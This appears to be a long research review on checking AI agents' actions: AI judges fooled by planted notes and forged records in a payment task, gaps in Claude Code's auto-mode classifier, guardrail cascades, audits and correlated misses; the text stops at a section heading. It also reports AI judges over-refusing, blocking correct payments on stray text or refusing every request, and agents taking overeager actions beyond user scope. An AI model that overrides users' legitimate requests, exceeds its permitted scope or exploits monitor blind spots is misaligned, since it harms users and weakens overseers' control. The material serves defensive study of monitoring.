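An approval rule is safe if it never approves a fraudulent payment. It is usable, or "live" in Zanolini's terms, if it never blocks a correct one. A rule can be both only if no group from the fraud list, combined with any group from the blocking list, includes every judge.

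To see why, suppose two such groups together include every judge. An attacker can make the whole blocking group reject a correct payment, so that only members of the fraud group approve it. The attacker can also get those same members to approve a fraudulent payment that the other judges reject. The system receives identical verdicts in both cases but would have to pay in the first and refuse in the second.

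In Zanolini's example, three checks read the invoice, the accounting record and the portal. Each check is either an AI judge or a rule engine, a program that compares the payment's fields with a record. On any one payment, the attacker can either forge one source or plant one note. A note can persuade AI judges to block a payment but has no effect on a rule engine.

| Attack | Who approves, with a judge on the invoice and engines on the other two | Who approves, with judges on the invoice and portal and an engine on the accounting record |
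|---|---|---|
| Note planted against a correct payment | Both engines | The engine |
| Accounting record forged to support a fraud | The accounting engine | The engine |
| Accounting record forged to block a correct payment | The judge and the portal engine | Both judges |

With two engines, each attack fools only one check. One entry from each list can't together cover all three checks, so the condition holds, and the rule "pay if two checks approve" is both safe and usable.

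With one engine, a note can fool both judges and a forged accounting record can fool the engine, so the two attacks together can affect all three checks. If only the engine approves, the payment could be correct, with a note that fooled the judges, or fraudulent, with a forged record that fooled the engine. Paying would let the fraud through, and refusing would let the note block a correct payment. No rule can avoid both errors, even though the two attacks never occur on the same payment.

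### From one list to two

Zanolini pre-registered the hypotheses and pass criteria for both main studies. The pilot used 2,200 test cases and the classical single list. An attack counted as fooling a judge if the judge gave the wrong verdict on at least half of that attack's payments.

The pilot failed its own test because two groups on the list together included all twelve judges, which under the classical theory meant that no rule could be both safe and usable. This result triggered a stopping criterion that cancelled the planned larger study. However, both groups had blocked correct payments, and neither had approved frauds. Zanolini worked out the two-list version from these results, then froze a new protocol and tested it on 6,560 new cases with stronger attacks.

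In the new study, the groups that approved frauds were exactly the three groups of four judges that shared a source. This follows partly from the design, because only the four judges who share a source see a forged document from it. The more informative result is that the justification, which all twelve judges read, was almost useless for getting a fraud approved. Even the best justification persuaded its target to approve only 8.3% of the frauds used to develop it.

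Judges that shared a source tended to fail on the same cases (rank correlation 0.70), but running on the same model made almost no difference (0.01). For this type of attack, two copies of one model that read different records give better protection than two different models that read the same record.

A shared model could still be harmful. The judges only had to compare a few fields, and they rarely made mistakes when they weren't under attack. Zanolini had also changed their instructions before the attacks began, because under the original wording one Llama judge approved 6 of 20 ordinary frauds. On decisions that require more judgement, models may have blind spots that a separate source of evidence wouldn't remove.

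Attacks meant to block correct payments had very different results. All 38 notes aimed at one or two of the models made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments they targeted. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, 9 to Llama and none to Gemma. The largest groups of judges that failed under a single attack had 8 to 10 members and included readers of all three sources. When Zanolini hid the justification from the judges, no note made any model block more than 6.7% of correct payments.

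### Counting sources instead of votes

These results explain why counting votes works badly. A forged source can produce four false approvals, so a safe threshold is at least five. But a successful note may leave only two to four judges willing to approve a correct payment. A threshold that stops the fraud will then often block the correct payment too.

Zanolini's alternative is to pay if the judges that approve have read at least two different sources between them. Two approvals can be enough, but four are not if all the judges read only the same invoice. The table shows the results on attacks that Zanolini had not used to choose the rules' settings.

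| Rule for paying | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve judges approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| At least seven approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| At least five approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The first rule, a pure veto chain, approved no frauds, but a single gullible judge could stop a payment. The weighted vote, which gives more weight to judges that had been more accurate, was the best rule based on votes. The two-source rule approved the same share of frauds but blocked about an eighth as many correct payments.

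Almost all of the correct payments in the test came with an attack, so 0.9% isn't a false-alarm rate for ordinary business. In four tests, Zanolini chose the rules' settings without any attacks aimed at one of the models, then tested the rules on those attacks. The two-source rule still did better each time, but in three of the tests the difference was smaller than the 5 percentage points set in advance as a meaningful gain.

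The remaining frauds got through when a judge that didn't rely on the forged source made a mistake of its own. A stricter version of the rule, which allows for one such mistake, approved no frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

An attacker who knows the rule can choose the attack that works best against it. When Zanolini simulated this choice, the worst available attack blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule and 60% under the weighted vote. Neither rule approved any frauds. In another test, a small model rewrote its notes to try to change the rule's decisions. It changed none of the decisions on new payments under either rule, though a stronger attacker might.

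### The attack that broke the condition

Zanolini predicted that, in the worst case, the fraud list and the blocking list would satisfy the condition for a safe and usable rule, but they did not. One note, written to fool Gemma, made ten of the twelve judges block correct payments. The two that still approved them, one running on Qwen and one on Gemma, both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two judges approve a fraud, so no rule for these twelve judges is safe and usable against every attack in the study.

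Qwen's invoice judge blocked 40% of the correct payments in this attack, just below the 50% that counts as being fooled. The condition narrowly failed, holding in 75% of random resamples of the data when the protocol required 80%. Zanolini reported this as a negative result, as agreed in advance.

A second pre-registered analysis added a rule engine that compares each payment with the accounting record. The note doesn't affect the engine, so the remaining approvals again came from two sources, and the condition held in every resample. With the engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote blocked 5.8%.

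One rule engine was enough against the attacks in this study, but it would not be enough against every attacker. Someone who forged the accounting record could make the engine reject a correct payment, and a note that persuaded all twelve AI judges to reject it too would leave nobody to approve it. A company needs three rule engines, each reading its own independent record, to withstand an attacker who can do both. If one record is forged, two engines still approve a correct payment, and at most one approves a fraudulent payment.

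Zanolini concedes that three rule engines would make the AI judges unnecessary for this task if all three sources were structured records. Real invoices arrive as emails and portals are web pages, so software has to find the amount before comparing it. A rule engine also can't assess a contract clause or detect that a payment is implausible when it matches every record.

### Larger models

Zanolini also tested larger models on 340 of the pilot's cases, without pre-registering these runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made mistakes only when someone had forged the source they were reading. Gemini 4 Argon did the same, except that it obeyed one planted notice and blocked a correct payment. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, blocked 45% of the correct payments when the justification contained a misleading note.

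The attacks in these runs targeted the small models, so Zanolini also had two other language models write new attacks against Opus. The stronger one fooled Opus on none of 640 new verdicts. The weaker one succeeded only by accident, when it refused to write a note and its refusal ended up in the invoice email as the note. Opus treated the stray text as a sign of tampering and blocked 11 of 40 correct payments. In a follow-up, Opus blocked 30% of correct payments that came with the same text and none that came with a neutral sentence. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none in either case.

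Such caution isn't necessarily a fault, but in a veto chain it can block many correct payments. Suppose a rule engine reads the accounting record, one AI judge reads an invoice, and another reads a portal, and both the invoice and the portal look suspicious. If the engine approves every correct payment and each judge independently blocks 30% of them, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% get through when all three checks must approve. If two approvals are enough, 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% get through, because only one judge has to approve alongside the engine.

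Counting sources isn't always better than counting votes. The two-source rule is most useful when planted text can persuade some of the judges but not all of them. With one Opus judge and one Astra judge on each source, every rule that required approvals from two of the three sources approved no frauds and blocked no correct payments, whether it counted judges or sources. With three DeepSeek judges, every safe rule blocked at least 34.5% of correct payments, because a note that fooled one judge often fooled the others too.

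### Which actions have independent records

All of these numbers come from one invented payment task. Zanolini expects the approach to carry over to refunds, changes of bank details and access requests, because a company can check each against records that the requester doesn't control. It is less suited to decisions that competent judges may disagree on or that have only one source of evidence.

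The sources must also be independent. If the accounting system copies its bank details from the vendor's portal, a forged portal entry corrupts both, so they count as one source. An attacker who can forge two independent records defeats the two-source rule.

A database deletion might qualify. PocketOS could have blocked the call unless both the cloud provider's records and its own inventory listed the target as a test copy. An agent that mistook the live database for a test copy would then have failed the check, however confident it was. This assumes that someone kept the inventory accurate and that the agent couldn't edit it.

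Separate evidence also can't help when the request itself is the problem. If an attacker takes over an employee's account and asks for a payment that matches every record, all the sources will support it. A company needs other controls for these cases, such as a list of approved payees or a rule that two people must authorise the request.

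## What is missed when a cheap check can clear an action alone

Independent records help only when an action reaches a check that reads them. In a product like Claude Code, a check that uses fewer resources clears most actions before they get that far. This early clearing produces most of the savings from stacking checks, but it is also an obvious thing for sceptics to question. An early check that can only block actions doesn't reduce coverage, wherever it sits in the pipeline, but one that can give final approval might.

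### The first check sets a floor

The pipeline's miss rate is a + u × m, so however good the later checks are, it can't fall below a, the share of dangerous actions that the first check clears outright.

In an escalation cascade, the later checks can clear actions too. If they release shares r2, r3 and so on of the dangerous actions that reach them, the miss rate is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − r2)(1 − r3)…

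With four checks that each let go of 5% of the dangerous actions they receive, this comes to 18.5%.

A cascade can still be the better choice for a given budget, depending on how many dangerous actions each check misses in practice. Suppose the best judge a company can afford to run on every action misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a probe clears some actions first, the company can afford a better judge that misses only 3% of the dangerous actions it receives. If the probe clears 4% of dangerous actions, the cascade misses 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 6.9%, which is better than the single judge. If the probe clears 12%, the cascade misses at least 12%, which is worse than the single judge no matter how good the judge behind the probe is.

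### How Claude Code decides

Auto mode is the part of Claude Code that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's current documentation, each action goes through a fixed order of steps, and the first one that matches decides:

1. The user's own rules allow certain tools and commands, block them or force a prompt.
2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory, with exceptions such as edits to protected files.
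3. Nearly everything else goes to the two-stage classifier, an AI judge that runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A dangerous action can therefore get through on a user's rule, as a file edit, or at either stage of the classifier.

The fallback in step 4 needs a user. Anthropic originally had Claude Code stop the process at that point in an unattended run. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action, which gives it more chances to find a route that the classifier approves.

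Anthropic tried other combinations before choosing to show the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

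### What the second stage releases

Anthropic published results for each stage on three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents, real overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
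| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had caught, but only 4% of the synthetic thefts. It also released about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged, so it separates harmless calls from harmful ones fairly well.

Without the second stage, auto mode would be hard to use. In a session with 240 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 20, enough to return control to the user. The number of dangerous actions the second stage releases depends on how common such actions are, which these figures don't measure. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 780 false alarms for each dangerous action it released. That seems a good trade for routine coding but a bad one for an agent that can delete a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review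 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The 17% is a rough figure. It corresponds to about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic was also measuring its own product. It collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the first stage on these same cases, so the 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new ones.

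Anthropic has since tried to limit what the classifier can approve. It added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier is supposed to block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the company. A convincing sign of consent should no longer matter for these actions, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

### Actions that skip the classifier

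Letting file edits skip the classifier can leave it blind to many of an agent's changes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 development and operations tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of them never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. For example, when the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state.

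Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions overall, and 70.3% of those that the classifier received. These two figures are enough to work out the floor. If s is the share of dangerous actions that skipped the classifier, then

0.81 = s + (1 − s) × 0.703

and s is about 36%. A perfect classifier would still have left more than a third of the dangerous actions in this test undetected.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload is so different. Anthropic lets edits skip the classifier because developers can review and reverse them through version control. That works for source code, but less well for a file that another program acts on immediately. According to the current documentation, the classifier checks certain changes later, when the agent commits or pushes them, such as a deployment script that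 would send a secret to a new destination.

Users' own rules could open a much larger gap. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows shell commands. It says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. People write these rules to avoid prompts. If the broad rules stayed active in auto mode, the commands most able to do damage would skip the classifier. Auto mode therefore sets those rules aside and keeps only narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will never be complete.

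### Misses that come from missing information

Late in 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They counted only actions that reached each product's AI judge. Claude Code's judge approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The samples are small, and the verdicts vary from run to run. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's judge missed 13, 10 and 16.

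Using a stronger model as the judge didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 permitted actions.

A better explanation for most of the misses is that the judges lacked a rule to apply. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke restrictions that neither the user's request nor the tool results stated. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence about the permitted scope, the judges' miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code, whereas moving a threshold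 normally reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

These results also show how withholding tool results affects detection. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, and the job's owner appears only in the output of an earlier query. When the scope was stated, judges in a common test procedure missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. The tests didn't include hostile text in those outputs, which is the danger Anthropic wants to avoid.

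Claude Code now supplies some of the missing facts without relying on the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks the state of the project's files and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public. Anthropic added more such context after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

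### One filter with two settings

Auto mode has too many parts to show how much it misses because of early clearing alone. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a simpler system that screens chat prompts. They asked Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability instead of text, how likely each of 970 prompts was to be harmful, and placed it in front of a small language model.

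The full filter blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or higher. The tiered filter blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or higher and cleared those below 0.3. For scores in between, the small model wrote an answer, and Jev reviewed it before releasing it.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Full filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
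| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Full filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered filter with better thresholds | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The tiered filter refused far fewer harmless prompts than the full filter but answered more than twice as many harmful ones. However, the fourth row shows that the full filter with a higher threshold would have matched the tiered filter's refusal rate while answering fewer harmful prompts. Most of the difference therefore came from the thresholds. Tuning all the tiered filter's thresholds gave it a slight lead, but this disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the rest.

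Their counts also show where the tiered filter's 40 misses came from. Among the harmful prompts that got an answer, the first check cleared 11 and sent another 36 to the second check, which released 29. At these settings, letting the second check clear prompts caused more misses than letting the first one do so.

Some of those releases may have been correct. The reviewer judged only the answer, and a weak model can give a harmless answer to a harmful question. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts and found that six were safe, so the miss rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

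### A lower threshold for the first check

The simplest remedy is to let the first check clear only what looks very safe. Anthropic did this in auto mode and Constitutional Classifiers++, and the second stage in each still handled only about a tenth of the traffic. But this works only if the first check scores nearly all dangerous actions as riskier than most harmless ones.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested three cheap checks, including Jev, on 47,611 examples, most of them texts with planted instructions. Each check decided the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to GPT-5.5. To bring the overall miss rate down to 1%, all three had to send more than 91.8% of the examples to GPT-5.5. The average wait was then at best about 5% shorter than when GPT-5.5 checked everything.

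The first-stage checks were often confident when they were wrong. The larger of two Prompt Guard classifiers gave the attacks it missed an average score that implied a 1% chance of an attack. A threshold low enough to catch these attacks sends almost everything to the second stage, though the exact share won't carry over to ordinary traffic because 88% of the test set was attacks. GPT-5.5 was also set to prioritize avoiding misses above almost everything else, and the combined systems blocked over 40% of harmless examples.

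A low first threshold also doesn't stop dangerous actions that the second stage releases. Designers have to test that stage on the actions that reach it.

### Random audits

Once a first check has cleared an action, nobody learns whether the check was right unless something goes visibly wrong. The check could start clearing a new kind of dangerous action, and the log would look normal. Database researchers solved a similar problem by testing a random sample of the items their filters had dropped. Here the sample has to come from the actions the first check cleared.

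Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, give a formal version. A weak check scores each answer from a language model, and the system accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends the rest to a strong check. With a small probability q, it also sends an answer that it would otherwise have accepted. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer, the system adjusts its threshold τ for accepting:

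new τ = τ + η × (c − α) / q

Here c is 1 if the wrong answer scored above the threshold and 0 if it didn't, α is the share of wrong answers that the designer is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by q compensates for the errors that the audit didn't sample, so at an audit rate of 1%, each error found counts a hundred times. For answers in the uncertain range, which always go to the strong check, q is 1.

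Kiyani and colleagues prove that their method keeps the share of wrong answers accepted close to α, regardless of which questions arrive or how bad the weak check is. On small Sudoku puzzles, the method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. Using the strong check on every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks per puzzle.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Its margin of error shrinks as the number of wrong answers, N, grows, and the main term is √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)), where q is the audit rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 95% confidence and a 1% audit rate, N has to be about 350,000 before this term falls to 5 percentage points. Few companies will see that many dangerous actions. If a first check clears a million actions and 50 of them are dangerous, a 1% audit will find 0.5 of the dangerous ones on average.

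Audits are still worth running, because even one discovery can expose a whole class of misses. A company could audit deletions and payments more often than other actions, as long as it accounts for the different rates when it estimates the total. The theory also assumes the strong check's verdict is correct. If the auditor has the same blind spot as the first check, the audit will find nothing there.

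### Passing on the cases that a stronger check would correct

Many cascades send a case to the second check when the first check's confidence score is low. This requires scores that reflect real probabilities. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models and found that their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 6% to 28% on average. A simple correction brought the gap below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter model then came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

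The first check should pass on the cases that the second would correct, and these aren't always the ones it is uncertain about. If it passes on only uncertain cases, its confident mistakes never reach the second check, and the second check adds nothing where it makes the same mistake. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of ideal routing between two of Meta's guard models. The larger model corrected the smaller one on only 5.27% of a set of test conversations. Using it for just those cases would have given an F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the smaller model alone and 0.71 for the larger one. The combination can beat the larger model because it keeps the smaller model's answer where only the larger one is wrong.

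No real system can identify those cases perfectly, since that requires knowing the right answers. Lee and colleagues trained a small router to predict them from the smaller model's activations. The router's average F1 score for finding the cases to pass on was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for routing by uncertainty. They point out that a small model's confidence, even if perfectly calibrated, doesn't show whether the larger model would answer correctly.

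Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, apply the idea to a probe backed by a larger model, which they call the expert. They define the value of consulting the expert on a case as

value = expert's probability for the correct verdict − probe's probability for the correct verdict

The value is positive when the expert would improve the verdict and negative when it would worsen it. A second probe learns to predict this value from examples with known answers, and the system consults the expert when the prediction exceeds a threshold. In one test conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe classified this as low-stakes with high confidence, so routing by uncertainty left the mistake uncorrected, but routing by the second probe's prediction sent the conversation to the expert.

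When the system could consult the expert on at most 35% of cases, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than routing by uncertainty. With a weak expert that did worse than the probe overall, the gain was 6.6 points, and the system consulted the expert on only about 35% of cases even when the budget allowed more. For the strong expert, the rank correlation between predicted and actual value was only 0.33.

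The method also provides a statistical guarantee. A designer sets either a maximum share of expert calls or a minimum accuracy, and the system tests candidate thresholds on held-out examples before using one. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence and repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of their data. Accuracy fell short in 5.6% of the splits, within the 10% allowed. When they simply picked a threshold that looked accurate enough on the held-out examples, it fell short in 43.6%. However, in about a third of the splits no threshold passed the test, and with those that did pass, the system consulted the expert more than twice as often as with the simpler method.

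Accuracy would be a poor target for checks on an agent's actions, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a check that clears everything is 99.9% accurate. The same method could guarantee a maximum miss rate instead, but only with enough dangerous examples. To certify a miss rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a company needs at least 45 dangerous actions that the pipeline hasn't seen before, and the pipeline must catch all of them. Certifying a miss rate below 1% takes 230. The guarantee also requires future dangerous actions to resemble those examples, and an attacker who learns what the first check clears will try to use actions that don't.

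## Whether rules and AI judges miss the same agent actions

A company that already has an AI judge checking its agent's actions could add a second judge or a set of rules. The better choice is whichever catches more of what the first judge misses, and testing each check separately doesn't show which one that is. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang ran rules and judges on the same 1,119 agent actions. The rules and the judges mostly missed different dangerous actions, while the judges tended to miss the same ones as each other. This is the best evidence so far for mixing methods, but the rules did far worse on kinds of action that their author hadn't planned for.

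### The actions and the checks

A good system should block 560 of the actions, allow 379 and attach a warning to the other 180. Yang measured misses on the 560 dangerous actions and false alarms on the 379 harmless ones, and left out the rest. All of the actions come from Yang's own project, AgentTrust, in three sets:

| Set | Dangerous actions | Relation to the rules | Share the rules missed |
|---|---|---|---|
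| Internal | 129 | The project tuned its rules on this set | 6.2% |
| Independent | 344 | The project wrote this set after the rules, then added rules for some of the cases they missed | 6.1% |
| Held-out | 87 | The default rules don't target its subjects, such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages | 52.9% |

A language model helped build the held-out set, and a person outside the project relabelled its cases without seeing the original labels. The project dropped the 31 cases, out of 224, on which the two sets of labels disagreed, so the remaining cases are fairly clear-cut. The rules still missed more than half of the dangerous cases that remained.

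Each of the 174 rules looks for a pattern in the text of the action. The four judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Unlike Claude Code's judge, they saw only the proposed action, not the user's request.

Yang also hid a short human-written description of each action from the AI judges, because it often gave away the answer. In a separate run with a DeepSeek judge, including the description eliminated every miss on the held-out set. The rules' input did include the description, but removing it changed only 2 of their 560 verdicts on dangerous actions.

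The dangerous actions were a fixed set that nobody designed to get past these checks, so the results don't show how the checks would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Two possible second checks

Suppose the company's first judge is Opus, which missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. For now, a request for human review counts as a catch. The rules missed 75, or 13.4%. If the two missed actions independently, about 8 actions, or 1.4%, would get past both. The actual number was 7, or 1.3%.

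Haiku looks like a slightly better second check, since it also missed only 59 actions. If its misses were independent of Opus's, both judges would miss about 6 of the same actions, or 1.1%. But they both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%.

Of the 59 actions that got past Opus, the rules would have caught 52 and Haiku 30. Haiku missed 6% of the actions that Opus caught and 49% of those that Opus missed. The correlation between misses (φ) is about 0.43 for the two judges and about −0.02 for Opus and the rules.

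The other pairs followed the same pattern. With requests for review counted as misses, the median φ was 0.43 for the six pairs of judges and 0.01 for the four pairs that matched a judge with the rules. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the other four.

### Equivalent independent layers

A pair of very accurate checks can have a low joint miss rate even if their misses overlap heavily. To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the joint miss rate observed:

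equivalent independent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates, which is √(p1 p2) for two checks. If k checks miss actions independently, their joint miss rate is g^k, and the formula gives k.

For Opus and the rules, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 11.9%, and the formula gives

ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06

The value is slightly above 2 because the two checks shared slightly fewer misses than independence predicts, which could easily be chance. For Opus and Haiku it is

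ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32

On this measure, adding Haiku to Opus is worth about a third of an independent layer.

Complete overlap doesn't always give a value of 1. The joint miss rate is then the better check's own miss rate, so the lowest possible value is

ln(lowest single miss rate) / ln(g)

For checks that miss 5% and 20%, g is 10% and the floor is 1.30, so a reading of 1.3 would mean that the weaker check added nothing. For two equally accurate checks, the same reading would mean that the second one helped a little.

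The table gives some of the results, with requests for review counted as misses:

| Checks | Dangerous actions that all of them missed (of 560) | Equivalent independent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
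| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The six pairs of judges range from 1.22 to 1.44, and the four pairs that combine a judge with the rules range from 1.86 to 2.09. By this measure, the rules combined with any one judge let fewer dangerous actions through than all four judges together.

These numbers are based on few shared misses. Opus and the rules shared only seven, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang compared each rule–judge pair with each pair of judges. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in only 2 of 24 comparisons on the pooled data, but in at least 22 of 24 within each of the three sets. The rule–judge pairs scored higher in every set, but no single set is large enough to establish the difference.

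### Judges from different companies

Pairing judges from different companies gave only a small advantage in Yang's data. Pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model scored 1.34 to 1.44, against 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Even this advantage is doubtful, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older run that judged 90 actions at a time and did not record the exact model version.

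Yang therefore ran a DeepSeek judge on two of the sets, one action at a time, and recorded the model version on every call. DeepSeek scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with each of the other judges, no better than a pair of Claude models, and 1.83 when paired with the rules. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 scored only 1.26 together, even though they come from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same on a task unrelated to agents. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average φ between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics that converts a number of correlated votes, k, into a smaller number of independent ones:

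effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

This measures the information in a vote, whereas Yang's formula gives the chance that every check misses. Kohli's data showed both kinds of loss. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote beat the best single model on only one dataset, by 0.2 percentage points.

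Giving the judges different evidence, as Zanolini did with payments, might help more than using judges from different companies. Yang's judges all read the same text, so the test can't show how much different evidence would have reduced their shared misses.

### What a check adds to a stack

Developers usually report how well a check works alone. To test whether this predicts its value in a stack, Yang took three judges at a time and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added check caught. The table sums these counts across the four possible groups of three judges, so one action can count more than once. Requests for review count as misses.

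| Added check | Its own miss rate | Additional catches |
|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The 174 rules and an extra pack of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

Used alone, the rules and a fourth judge miss dangerous actions at nearly the same rate, but adding the rules to the other three judges produces about four times as many new catches as adding the fourth judge. The rules caught 17 of the 19 dangerous actions that all four judges missed.

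The extra pack of rules, meant to cover cloud services better, cut the rules' own miss rate by 20%. But the stack caught nothing new in the held-out set, because all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the pack newly caught. The score for equivalent independent layers fell from 1.76 to 1.56 for the rules and Haiku on that set, because the rules missed fewer actions on their own while the number that both checks missed stayed the same. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean a less safe stack. This was only one pack, and it newly caught fewer than 20 actions, so other packs might do better.

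Yang's second *AgentTrust* report suggests that more rules may not help, because an engineer fixing a service and a thief can read a stored password with the same command. An extra pack of rules raised accuracy from 40% to 70% on actions involving cloud identities and secrets, which often contain recognisable patterns. It made no difference on database actions, software packages or harmless monitoring commands that look suspicious. An AI judge can't tell the engineer from the thief by the command alone either, so it also needs information about who asked for the password and why.

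Independence also doesn't make up for a miss rate as high as the rules' 53% on the held-out set. On the independent set, Yang made 12 comparisons between a rule–judge pair and a pair of judges, and the rule–judge pair did significantly better in all of them. On the held-out set, it did better in only one. PocketOS lost its database through a request to a cloud provider, which is closer to the held-out cases than to the commands that the default rules cover best.

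Adding an AI judge to the rules also raises the false-alarm rate. In Yang's first *AgentTrust* report, a DeepSeek judge reviewed every action that the rules hadn't blocked. On the internal set, the share of dangerous actions missed fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The judge's own rate was 7.5%, so the combined rate would have been 9.6% if the two checks' false alarms were independent. Checks that rarely miss the same dangerous actions may also rarely flag the same harmless ones, and users would then face nearly all the false alarms from both.

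To avoid this, the second *AgentTrust* report lets the judge override the rules only when it is confident that an action is dangerous. On the independent set, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, this cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9%, and false alarms stayed at 2.1%. It worked badly on the held-out set, where the rules alone flagged 22.4% of harmless actions. The judge could add warnings but couldn't remove the rules' false alarms, so the combination was about 78% accurate, compared with about 85% for the judge alone.

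### How to count a request for review

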